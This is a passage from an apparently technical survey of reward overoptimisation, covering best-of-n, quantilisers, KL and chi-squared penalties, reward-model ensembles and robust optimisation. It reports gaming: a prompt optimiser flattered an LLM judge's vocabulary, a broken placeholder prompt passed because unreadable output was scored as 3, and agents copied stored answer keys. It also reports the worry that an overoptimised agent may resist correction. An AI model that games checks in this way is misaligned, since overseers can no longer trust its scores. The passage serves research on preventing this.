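The experiment gives good evidence that returns to data diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on log C without the square root fit about equally well, at 99.0%, and slightly better with noisy labels. The square root fit better by a statistically clear margin only for the larger proxies with clean labels.

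The experiment also differs importantly from the theory, in which comparisons reveal nothing about answers outside the dataset. Every test answer in the experiment was new, so the proxies had to generalise. The fits concern the height of the peak, not the n at which it occurred, so they do not directly test the rule for choosing K.

### Which errors matter during training

Best-of-n finds a rare high-scoring mistake as soon as n is large enough for the mistake to appear among the samples. Training with policy gradients, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, can respond quite differently to the same mistake. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied why. In their simplest model, the push that training gives to each output is

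(probability of the output) × (its proxy reward − the current average proxy reward).

An output gains ground quickly only if it already has a reasonable probability and scores above average. Errors in the proxy therefore have different effects:

| Error in the proxy | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad output scores higher than the best one | The true reward can end up low |
| A bad output that is more likely than the best one gets a middling score | Progress can slow down |
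| A wrong score is below the starting average | Usually little effect, unless the output is really the best |
| A very improbable output gets a wrong score | Little effect, unless training is long |
| A mediocre output that is more likely than the best one gets a low score | Progress can speed up |

The last row is the least intuitive. Suppose the best output has reward 1 and probability 1%, a mediocre output has reward 0.8 and probability 30%, and all other outputs have reward −1. The average reward is then −0.44. The push on the mediocre output is 0.3 × 1.24 = 0.372, about 26 times the push of 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.0144 on the best one, so training moves towards the mediocre output first. Once the policy gives that output nearly every time, the average is close to 0.8 and the best output is rarer than before, so progress almost stops.

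If the proxy wrongly scores the mediocre output at −1, training moves straight towards the best output. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save an arbitrarily long time if the best output is rare enough at the start. The proof assumes a simple policy, a single prompt and exact calculation of each training step.

A similar effect appeared in a real language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Each prompt contained two formatting requirements, such as starting the answer with a verb. When one requirement was much easier than the other, giving half a point for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only fully correct answers could lead it to learn both. When the requirements were about equally easy, both schemes tended to work. In some other cases, partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so neither scheme is always better.

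These results help explain why a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to how well training will go. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each and compared the gains with the reward models' accuracy at ranking answers. They then ignored ranking errors in which every rejected answer scored below the policy's average. This usually improved the correlation between accuracy and gains, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

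### Changing weights, selecting outputs and rewriting prompts

Besides training a model's weights or selecting among its outputs, developers can have a program repeatedly rewrite its prompt and keep the version with the highest score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* compares the three:

| | Weights | Selection | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What persists | The trained model | The scorer and the selection rule | The text of the prompt |
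| Common limit | KL penalty or amount of training | Number of samples | Length or number of edits |
| What people can inspect | Parameters, which are hard to interpret | The candidates and the choice made | Every change to the text |
| Main difficulty | Flaws are hard to trace | More samples expose rarer scoring errors | A small edit can change behaviour a lot |

None of these methods is always the safest. In the paper's five-output example, the base policy has a true reward of 0.31. When the proxy overrates rare outputs, best-of-8 raises the true reward to 0.68, but best-of-1,000 lowers it to about 0.10. A simple mathematical model of prompt rewriting, which can shift probabilities in only one direction and by a limited amount, reaches a true reward of 0.60. When the proxy instead overrates a common output, the same method lowers the true reward to 0.04.

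Distance from the base policy does not determine how much optimisation harms the goal, because a small change towards an error in the proxy can do more harm than a large change away from it. A limit on the number of edits gives even less assurance, because a single new sentence in a prompt can affect every answer.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes prompt rewriting in commercial use, mostly for reviewing legal documents. One measure used a language model to judge whether a system's explanation of a problem matched a human reviewer's. Changing the system's prompt raised the pass rate on this measure from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary that the judge favoured, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

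The test sets for this kind of task had fewer than 20 cases each, and the pass rates come from single runs. But rerunning an unchanged test usually altered the result by at most one case, so chance is unlikely to explain such a large jump. This is a clear example of gaming, but not of overoptimisation in the strict sense, because the measured precision did not fall.

Another of these programs, which was supposed to improve a prompt for rating code from 1 to 5, replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The rating model then returned text that the testing software could not read, and the software silently recorded a 3 for everything. This reduced the average error against the reference ratings from 0.96 to 0.92, because a constant 3 was closer to them than the original ratings were. The system therefore accepted the broken prompt as an improvement. Wahi now uses automatic checks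 that reject a faulty prompt even if a language model has approved it.

### What a gold model cannot show about human goals

Researchers use gold models partly because, as *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) points out, human evaluation is too slow to provide scores during training. But a gold model is itself a proxy for what people want, so these experiments measure the gap between a small reward model and a large one, but not the gap between the large one and human preferences.

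The gold score can therefore keep rising after performance on the real goal has started to fall. If both models overrate confident-sounding answers, optimising against the small model makes answers sound more confident and raises both scores, which the experiment records as progress. A fall in the gold score can also mislead, because it may reflect a quirk of the gold model that people would not care about.

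The gold model and the proxy are likely to share errors when they have similar origins. In the original experiment, both used the GPT-3 architecture, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correlations between reward models might limit how well the results transfer to real settings. Aouad and colleagues used models from different families, which probably reduces the problem but does not remove it, because such models learn from much of the same text. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which uses language models as both gold and proxy judges, also notes that its labels do not eliminate bias from the gold model.

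Replacing the gold model with human labels would remove only part of the gap, because people sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right. Gao and colleagues cite a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. A gold model trained on such judgements would reward the same behaviour.

The 2022 experiment also used models too weak to manipulate their scores deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for more capable models. Some of the agents Wahi tested found stored answer keys and copied them. On one set of contract tasks they passed every case, compared with about 68% without access to the answers. A smooth curve fitted at low optimisation pressure would not have predicted that jump, because the agents had found a new way to score.

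## Keeping the optimiser close to known behaviour

Strong optimisation often does harm by making very rare behaviour common, as when an agent learns to search for stored answer keys. Designers can limit this without knowing which behaviour will be harmful. They choose a base policy they trust, such as the actions experienced people take, and restrict how far the optimised policy may move from it. How well this works depends on how they measure the distance.

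### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a restricted optimiser called a quantiliser in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantiliser ranks actions from a trusted distribution by their proxy scores, then picks one at random from the top fraction q. For q = 1%, it could draw 10,000 actions from the distribution and choose randomly among the best 100. At q = 100% it imitates the trusted distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser.

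Every action in the top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and every other action gets a probability of zero. So no action is more than 1/q times as likely under the quantiliser, Q, as under the trusted distribution, P. If h(a) is the harm that action a does, and is never negative, then

Σ Q(a) × h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ P(a) × h(a).

Taylor's example of a dangerous maximiser is a system that has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. Suppose one in a million of the plans that human traders would make causes a crash, and these plans are also the most profitable. A maximiser will choose one of them. A quantiliser with q = 1% will do so at most once in 10,000 decisions, even if nobody knows which plans are dangerous.

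Best-of-100 also makes any answer at most 100 times as likely as it is under the base policy, so the same bound on harm applies. But the answer it selects outscores 99.0% of the base policy's answers on average, compared with 99.5% for the quantiliser. The quantiliser has the highest expected proxy score possible under this cap, because it gives the highest-scoring answers as much probability as the cap allows.

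An older idea is to let an agent choose any action that is good enough. One objection is that such an agent might build a maximiser to do its work, since that would certainly be good enough. MIRI points out that a quantiliser is unlikely to build one if the trusted distribution rarely includes that action.

### What the guarantee requires

The bound depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If one in a thousand of the traders' plans caused a crash, the quantiliser could cause a crash in a tenth of its decisions.

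*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's result as a guarantee about the goal. If the proxy never underrates an action, and overrates the actions in the trusted distribution by at most k on average, then the quantiliser's average goal value is at least its average proxy score minus k/q. The table assumes that proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that k is 0.005.

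| q | Average proxy score | Largest possible average error | Guaranteed goal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitation) | 0.500 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 50% | 0.750 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| 10% | 0.950 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| 0.1% | 0.9995 | 5 | −4.0 |

Moderate selection gives the best guarantee here, and selecting the top 1% guarantees no more than imitation does. Choosing q well requires knowing k, which is hard to estimate when most of it comes from rare disasters. An average error of 0.005 could come entirely from one action in a million that does 5,000 units of harm, and a sample of a few thousand actions would probably not include it.

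The guarantee also fails if the proxy underrates some actions. Suppose a hospital's proxy gives short operations higher scores, and half of its surgeons' operations include a slow final check that prevents complications. The proxy overrates the quick operations by 10 and underrates the careful ones by 10, so its errors average zero. A quantiliser with q = 50% picks only quick operations, where the average error is 10. If both errors were 1,000, the surgeons' average would still be zero but the quantiliser's would be 1,000, so a small average error among the surgeons doesn't limit the quantiliser's error. Carey proves that if the proxy may be wrong by any amount in either direction, only imitation has a guarantee.

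Repeated decisions are another difficulty. Suppose a crash happens only if a program makes two particular trades on the same day. If traders make each trade independently with probability 1 in 1,000, the chance of a crash is 1 in a million. A program that quantilises each trade separately at 1% could make each with probability 1 in 10, which raises the chance of a crash to 1 in 100. Quantilising the whole day's plan at 1% would limit that chance to 1 in 10,000, but it allows much less selection on each trade. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilisers to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, assuming that costs are independent. This assumption excludes harms like the crash, which comes from a combination of steps.

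Carey tested quantilisers in three simulated tasks with misleading proxies. A car was supposed to reach a finish line but was scored on how far right it was, so the optimiser parked it on the right-hand hill. A one-legged robot was rewarded for leaning forward and fell over. A pinball player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want.

The quantilisers learned to copy the highest-scoring human demonstrations, and they beat the optimiser on the true reward in all three tasks. With q = 1%, the quantiliser also did much better than plain imitation at the robot task, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation at the other two. Lack of data may be part of the reason, since the top 1% of the 380 pinball recordings is only about four games.

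### How a policy can get around a KL penalty

A quantiliser caps the probability ratio for every action. The usual penalty in language-model training limits only the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of that ratio. A policy can therefore make a few answers far more likely, as long as it still gives them rarely.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can exploit the proxy despite a penalty for diverging from the base policy when the proxy's errors have a heavy tail. Suppose that under the base policy the error ξ exceeds any value t above 1 with probability 1/t³. Consider a new policy under which ξ exceeds t with probability 10/t, and which otherwise behaves as before. When ξ exceeds t it averages 1.5t, so the average proxy score rises by about 10/t × 1.5t = 15, however large t is.

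| t | Chance of exceeding t, base policy | Chance of exceeding t, new policy | Gain in proxy | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 15 | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 15 | 0.020 | 1 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 0.0003 | 100 million |

As t grows, the KL divergence falls to almost nothing while the gain stays the same. Replacing the 10 with a larger number would increase the gain, and a high enough t would again make the divergence negligible. If ξ is independent of the goal, the answers with enormous errors are of ordinary quality, so the true reward hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues also show that independence isn't needed if the goal has a light tail, because any policy whose KL divergence is close to zero then has an average true reward close to the base policy's.

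The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a fixed penalty is more likely to increase both the proxy and the divergence, which could still improve performance on the goal. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a target value. A policy can then raise its proxy score by making rare errors more extreme, but it must either make those errors less often or lower the quality of its other answers. Once the errors provide most of the score, lowering that quality has less effect on the score. They support this with an informal model, not a proof.

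The penalty works much better when errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal. The ideal policy multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(M/β), which equals exp(G/β) × exp(ξ/β) because M = G + ξ. Since ξ is independent of G, the second factor does not affect the distribution of G. The goal therefore rises as much as it would if the designer optimised it directly with the same penalty. If G and ξ are normal with mean 0 and variances of 1 and 0.25, a β of 0.5 raises the average goal to 2 and the average proxy to 2.5, and reducing β further raises both without limit.

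Kwa and colleagues state this result for all light tails, which is slightly too broad. It holds for tails that fall faster than an exponential. If ξ is exponential with mean 1 and G is standard normal, an ideal policy exists only when β is above 1, because at lower values the proxy can grow faster than the penalty. The average goal under the ideal policy is 1/β, so it never passes 1.

### Selection by threshold and the tails of real reward models

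Kwa and colleagues found the same division when an optimiser accepts outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold and the errors are independent of the goal. Their result agrees with El-Mhamdi and Hoang's for normal and power-law errors. It also covers log-normal errors, for which El-Mhamdi and Hoang had only uncertain numerical results. With log-normal errors and a bounded goal, the average goal value eventually returns to what it was without selection as the threshold rises.

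Light tails are not enough without independence. In one of their examples, the goal is standard normal, and the proxy has normal errors with variance 4 when the goal is between −1 and 1, but no errors otherwise. The proxy is right on average at every level of the goal. Yet nearly all the highest scores come from the middle range, where errors are possible, so the average goal cannot grow beyond 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but a higher goal within the range still makes passing easier, so the limit is 1.)

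To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used both models to score 30,000 random strings of tokens, and used the larger one, Starling, to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The smaller model's scores were roughly normally distributed, and so were Starling's scores for the chat model's texts. Starling's scores for the random strings were ambiguous because of one outlier.

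Random samples contain little of the extreme tail, so they also searched for strings that Starling scored highly. The highest-scoring string was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13, while average reward would rise by only about 0.02. In the table above, by contrast, rare errors gave large gains with almost no divergence.

The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and the tests measured the tails of the proxy scores, not of the errors. Still, heavy tails probably do not explain the overoptimisation in the previous section's experiments. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors in those experiments depend on the goal, so that answers the proxy overrates tend to have features people dislike. A KL penalty is not guaranteed to prevent that in general, even with light tails.

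### Why chi-squared divergence is stricter

In the table of rare, extreme errors, chi-squared divergence grew from 10,000 to 100 million while KL shrank. A limit on chi-squared would have excluded all three policies. The reason is a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz). If a quantity has standard deviation σ under the base policy, a new policy can change its average by at most

σ × √χ².

In that example ξ has a standard deviation of about 0.87, so gaining 15 through errors requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 300. The inequality holds for any tail with finite variance, even when errors depend on the goal.

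The two measures also grow at very different rates for best-of-n. By Mroueh's formulas, if no scores tie, going from best-of-100 to best-of-10,000 raises KL from about 3.6 to 8.2 and chi-squared from about 49 to 5,000.

### A guarantee from correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues use chi-squared divergence to guarantee a minimum true reward. They require the proxy to have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that occur under the base policy. They define reward hacking as optimising for the proxy and getting a policy that earns less true reward than the base policy. Avoiding reward hacking in this sense is a weaker requirement than avoiding overoptimisation, since a policy that loses nearly all of its earlier gains in true reward still meets it.

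Their main theorem is

(gain in G)/σ_G ≥ (1/r) × [ (gain in M)/σ_M − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ].

The gains are relative to the base policy, and σ_G and σ_M are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under it. The theorem follows from measuring both rewards in standard deviations from their base averages. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error e, which has variance 1 and no correlation with the true reward under the base policy. The new policy can raise the average of e by at most √χ². Subtracting √(1 − r²) times this maximum from the gain in the proxy and dividing by r gives the bound.

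For example, suppose the correlation r is 0.9 and the proxy scores are normal. Best-of-10 raises the proxy by 1.54 standard deviations with a chi-squared divergence of 4.3, so the true reward must rise by at least 0.71 standard deviations. Best-of-100 raises the proxy by 2.51 standard deviations, but its divergence is 49, so the lower bound falls to −0.60. The true reward may well have risen further, but the correlation alone no longer guarantees any improvement.

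A designer can estimate r from a sample of the base policy's behaviour if someone can judge the true reward for that sample. When the right side of the inequality is positive, the new policy is not reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues do not guarantee that optimisation will always find such a policy.

### Why visited states matter

The chi-squared divergence in the theorem compares the two policies' visit counts, so it accounts for which states they reach. Penalties in language-model training compare the probabilities of actions in each state the policy reaches. The two are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single reply, but small changes in action can accumulate over a long task.

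One of the tests simulates patients with type 1 diabetes. The policy decides how much insulin to give, and the proxy puts too much weight on insulin's cost. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes almost the same actions as the base policy, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range, into states the base policy rarely reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can guarantee a minimum true reward in general.

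They compared the penalties in this and other tests. In the traffic test, a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers. The proxy is average speed, and the true reward is higher when total commuting time is shorter. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars blocked the slip roads so that traffic on the motorway could move faster. In the pandemic test, the policy sets lockdown rules and the proxy omits their political downsides. The language-model test uses a gold reward model as the true reward.

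The table shows the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. For penalties on visits, it gives the better of two versions, one of which counts states but not actions.

| Test | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on visits | Chi-squared on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
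| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Optimising the proxy without a penalty was much worse than the base policy in every test. Penalising changes in visits helped most in the glucose test, where penalising changes in actions gave no improvement. The evidence for chi-squared over KL is weaker. KL did better in the pandemic test, and the difference for the language model is smaller than the variation between KL runs. However, chi-squared tended to work over a wider range of penalty strengths. This is useful because a designer could not identify the best strength for each method, which the table shows, without measuring the true reward.

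Visit counts are hard to compute in large environments, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish the new policy's states from the base policy's, and used its output to estimate the divergence.

### Cautious selection from samples

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply the chi-squared divergence to choosing among sampled answers. They ask how well any method could do by sampling answers from a base policy π₀ and scoring them with an imperfect reward model. The result depends on coverage, which measures how readily the base policy produces good answers. For a better policy π*, the coverage coefficient C is the average of π*(y | x)/π₀(y | x) over answers drawn from π*. It equals one plus the chi-squared divergence of π* from the base policy. If 1% of the base policy's answers are good, a policy that gives only those answers, in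 their original proportions, has C = 100.

Huang and colleagues prove that every method has some problem on which it falls short of π* by at least

¼ × √(C × ε²),

where ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the base policy's answers. With C = 100 and ε = 0.1, the shortfall is at least 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. More samples cannot remove it, because the reward model does not contain the missing information. A better reward model would help, as would a base policy that gives good answers more often.

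Best-of-n can match this limit if n is well chosen and no answer is too much more likely under π* than under the base policy. It can fall short when that probability ratio is small only on average, and it gets worse once n is too large. Huang and colleagues therefore designed an alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, which applies a chi-squared penalty when choosing among samples.

A KL penalty makes an answer's probability grow exponentially with its reward, whereas a chi-squared penalty makes it grow in a straight line. With a penalty of β/2 times chi-squared, the ideal policy multiplies the base probability of an answer with reward r by

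max(0, (r − λ)/β),

where λ is a cutoff that makes the probabilities sum to 1. If β is 0.1, an extra point of reward adds 10 to this multiplier once the answer is above the cutoff, instead of multiplying the probability by about 22,000 as under a KL penalty. The algorithm uses its samples to estimate the cutoff, then accepts answers at random in proportion to the multiplier. More samples make this approximation more accurate but do not make the selection stricter.

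Huang and colleagues tested both methods on school maths problems, using a reward model as the proxy and correct answers as the goal. The accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the new method's accuracy did not fall. The designer no longer has to choose n carefully, but still has to choose β, because the method relies too much on the reward model if β is too small.

### The cost to useful novelty

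A limit on unusual behaviour applies to good ideas as well as bad ones. If experts would think of a certain cure once in a billion attempts, a quantiliser with q = 1% proposes it at most once in 10 million. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* makes the related objection that quantilising a model that imitates people provides little selection for the computation it uses, and that a larger model with more training would probably be more capable. With q = 1%, for example, each choice needs about 100 samples and provides log₂(100), or about 6.6, bits of selection.

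In the simulations by Laidlaw and colleagues, the penalty limited improvement much more in some tests than in others. Training on the true reward shows roughly how much improvement over the base policy was possible. The best penalised policies achieved about 84% of that improvement in the traffic test and 86% in the glucose test, but only 21% in the pandemic test.

A more capable base policy makes good ideas more common, but it may also do the same for dangerous ones. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* warns that a model asked to imitate very capable agents may sometimes imitate deceptive ones. Repeatedly training a new base policy on the quantiliser's choices does not avoid the limit either. After three rounds with q = 1%, an action can be a million times as likely as at the start, so a one-in-a-million harm could become certain.

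Taylor's proposal for "targeted-impact" quantilisation is less restrictive than general quantilisation because it requires low impact only in a chosen domain. A system that designs drugs, for instance, might be free to propose any molecule but have to order materials and run experiments much as people do. The designer must know where harm could occur, which a general quantiliser does not require.

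The theorem based on correlation suggests another answer, letting the distance depend on how good the proxy is. The penalty term contains √(1 − r²), so raising r from 0.9 to 0.99 allows a chi-squared almost ten times as large for the same possible error. If a computer can check the goal exactly, as it can for a formal proof, r is 1 and there is no reason to stay close. Staying close is most valuable in tasks where people cannot reliably recognise a bad result, but in those tasks they would also find it hardest to tell whether an unusual proposal was good.

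### Whether all optimisation needs a limit

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue for limiting the optimisation of general-purpose AI systems as a whole. Training objectives only approximate what developers want, and trained models only approximately satisfy those objectives, because data, computing power and model size are finite. Nobody can write down the true goal, so nobody can determine the tail of the discrepancy or calculate in advance where optimisation will start to do harm. They add that a capable agent optimised too far may resist correction, which people might be unable to reverse. They propose stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or limiting the model's size so that it cannot be optimised beyond some point.

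The case for caution is strongest where harm is irreversible, because developers can often find a turning point by measuring the goal as optimisation increases, but only if they can go back after passing it. Maier and colleagues go further and call it a "plausible default" that more optimisation makes things worse, because the discrepancy between the proxy and the goal can grow in any of the many respects that the proxy leaves unconstrained. That makes large errors possible, but it does not establish how common they are compared with large gains in the goal. The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined seemed to have light tails.

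The proposal also does not say where the limit should be. Nobody can tell how large a margin early stopping leaves without knowing where harm begins. Quantilisers and chi-squared penalties partly avoid this problem, because their guarantees depend on the trusted policy's average harm or on the proxy's correlation with the goal, which people can at least try to measure from existing behaviour. But both methods require a policy that is already safe, and it is unclear what that would be for a system doing things no person has done.

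The experiments so far give less support to restricting model size. In those described in the previous section, smaller policies were as prone to overoptimisation as larger ones, and sometimes more so. These results suggest that a smaller model can still exploit a flawed proxy, but they do not address the danger that concerns Maier and colleagues most, because all the models were too weak to resist correction.

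## Lowering scores that are uncertain

The limits in the previous section restrict unusual behaviour even when the proxy scores it correctly. A designer can instead lower the proxy score only where the scorer has little evidence. This helps because optimisation favours overestimates, which tend to be largest in cases unlike those the scorer was trained on.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies this idea to best-of-n sampling. The system picks the answer with the highest value of

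score − λ × uncertainty,

where λ sets how cautious it is. If λ is 1, an answer that scores 5 with an uncertainty of 0.5 beats one that scores 7 with an uncertainty of 3, by 4.5 to 4. The method works if the lowered score never exceeds an answer's true reward and comes close to it for good answers. The chosen answer is then worth at least its lowered score, which is at least as high as the best answer's lowered score, and that is close to what the best answer is worth. The difficulty is to find a measure of uncertainty that is large wherever the scorer is badly wrong.

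### Treating a written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as evidence about the goal instead of its definition. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She designs the reward with maps of dirt and grass in mind, but the robot later encounters lava, which the reward does not cover.

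Their model assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the setting they have in mind:

P(written reward | goal) ∝ exp(c × average true reward it leads to in that setting),

where a higher c means a more skilled designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible goal. Since the engineer's maps had no lava, a goal that penalises lava explains her reward as well as one that ignores it. The robot therefore learns something about dirt and grass but nothing about lava.

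A robot that is uncertain about the value of lava may still cross it if it maximises its average score. Suppose reaching the target adds 10 points and each step subtracts 1 point. A short route takes 4 steps and crosses lava, while a detour takes 8 steps and avoids it. If crossing the lava is equally likely to add −10, 0 or 10 points, the short route scores −4, 6 or 16, which averages 6. The detour always scores 2, so the robot crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour.

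In simulations, this robot reliably avoided lava when its sensors identified each type of terrain. It also did well without a lava sensor when the designer fitted the reward directly to raw sensor readings. It did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, partly because the classifier could label lava as the target.

The same caution would make the robot avoid a pot of gold that the engineer had not thought of. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will need to ask the designer about such cases. The method also requires that the goals the robot considers include the true goal or something close to it.

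### Combining several reward models

A designer can estimate the uncertainty in a learned reward by training several reward models, called an ensemble, and seeing where they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The table applies them to a good answer and three exploits, which are bad answers that some of the models overrate.

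| Answer | Scores from five models | Mean | Minimum | Mean − ½ × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.00 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Exploit that fools one model | 8, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.40 | 1.0 | −1.52 |
| Exploit that fools four models | 3, 3, 3, 3, −1 | 2.20 | −1.0 | 0.92 |
| Exploit that fools all five | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 | 3.0 | 3.00 |

An optimiser that uses the mean ranks every exploit above the good answer. With either of the other rules, it ranks the good answer above the first two exploits but not above the third. However, these rules could also make it reject an excellent answer that one model happened to misjudge, because that answer could have the same scores as the exploit that fools four models.

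Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules come from one formula:

−β × log( average of exp(−score/β) ).

This is the lowest value an adversary can reach by giving more weight to the low scores, when β times the KL divergence from the original weights is added to the average as a penalty. A very large β gives the mean and a very small one gives the minimum. For the exploit that fools four models, the result is 2.06 when β is 10, 0.54 when β is 1 and −0.84 when β is 0.1.

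If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. For other distributions, this variance rule can lower the score too much. With β = 0.1, it gives this exploit a score of −10.6, although no model scored it below −1. The variance is also hard to estimate from so few models. With five, the typical error is about 71%. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because finer details of the distribution are even harder to estimate.

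Taking the minimum across models also makes sense only if their scores share a zero point. Suppose one model scores two answers 10 and 6, and another scores them 4 and 5. The second answer has the higher minimum, 5 against 4. Adding 10 to all of the second model's scores changes none of its preferences, but the first answer now has the higher minimum, 10 against 6. Training on comparisons does not determine this constant, so *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) added a term to the training objective that keeps each pair's scores centred near zero.

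### Early results with ensembles

Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters. Each ensemble had five smaller reward models, trained on the same data with different random seeds. In some runs they deliberately mislabelled 25% of the comparisons, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, ensembles improved the final gold score over single models by up to about 30% when labels were clean and up to about 75% when they were noisy. Gold scores for single models tend to peak at a lower n, so the gain over a single model with a well-chosen n would be smaller. As n increased, the gold score did not fall when the ensemble used the minimum or the variance rule, but it did fall when the ensemble used the mean and labels were noisy.

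Reinforcement learning still needed a KL penalty. A coefficient of 0.01 was enough to prevent overoptimisation with the minimum or the variance rule, while a single model needed 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. Coste and colleagues also found that, with noisy labels, the variance of the models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when training optimised the mean, but only by about 20% with the variance rule. This supports the idea that optimisation moves towards outputs on which scorers disagree.

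Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether it matters how the reward models differ. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on two of the three tasks.

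Models with the same pretraining often made the same errors. When one model picked the best of n answers, others with the same pretraining tended to overrate its choice too, while those with different pretraining gave it much lower scores. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining therefore worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, the kind Coste and colleagues used, though both kinds beat single models.

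Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the minimum of an ensemble's scores worked worse than taking the mean, the median, or the mean minus the standard deviation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) prefers the minimum, so the best rule probably depends on the ensemble. A full ensemble also takes extra memory and computation, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes. *Scalable Ensembling* reduces both by giving one shared network several scoring layers, but the results on pretraining suggest that such scorers will share many errors.

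### Training against the worst plausible reward

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) extends the chi-squared method of Laidlaw and colleagues from the previous section. It considers every reward that could be the true one, given its correlation with the proxy, instead of training several scorers.

Suppose all rewards have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The set contains every reward whose correlation with the proxy M is r under that policy. Each can be written as r × M + √(1 − r²) × e, where e has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with M under the base policy. For a new policy π, the worst reward in the set makes e as low as possible, which gives an average of

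r × E_π(M) − √(1 − r²) × √( χ² − E_π(M)² ).

Training maximises this worst case, so the method is called max-min. The chi-squared divergence measures the whole change in behaviour, but the part of that change that raised the proxy cannot also lower e, because e is uncorrelated with M. The formula therefore subtracts E_π(M)² from the divergence, which the earlier bound did not. If r is 0.9 and the proxy scores are normal, the guaranteed gain from best-of-10 rises from 0.71 to 0.78 standard deviations.

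The table compares the two methods. In the tomato test, a robot should water tomatoes but gets extra proxy reward at a sprinkler. The worst case is measured in standard deviations relative to the base policy. It excludes behaviour that the base policy never shows, for which the worst case has no lower limit.

| Test | True reward, base policy | True reward, chi-squared | True reward, max-min | Worst case, chi-squared | Worst case, max-min |
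|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5.31 million | −63 |
| Glucose (true reward in thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
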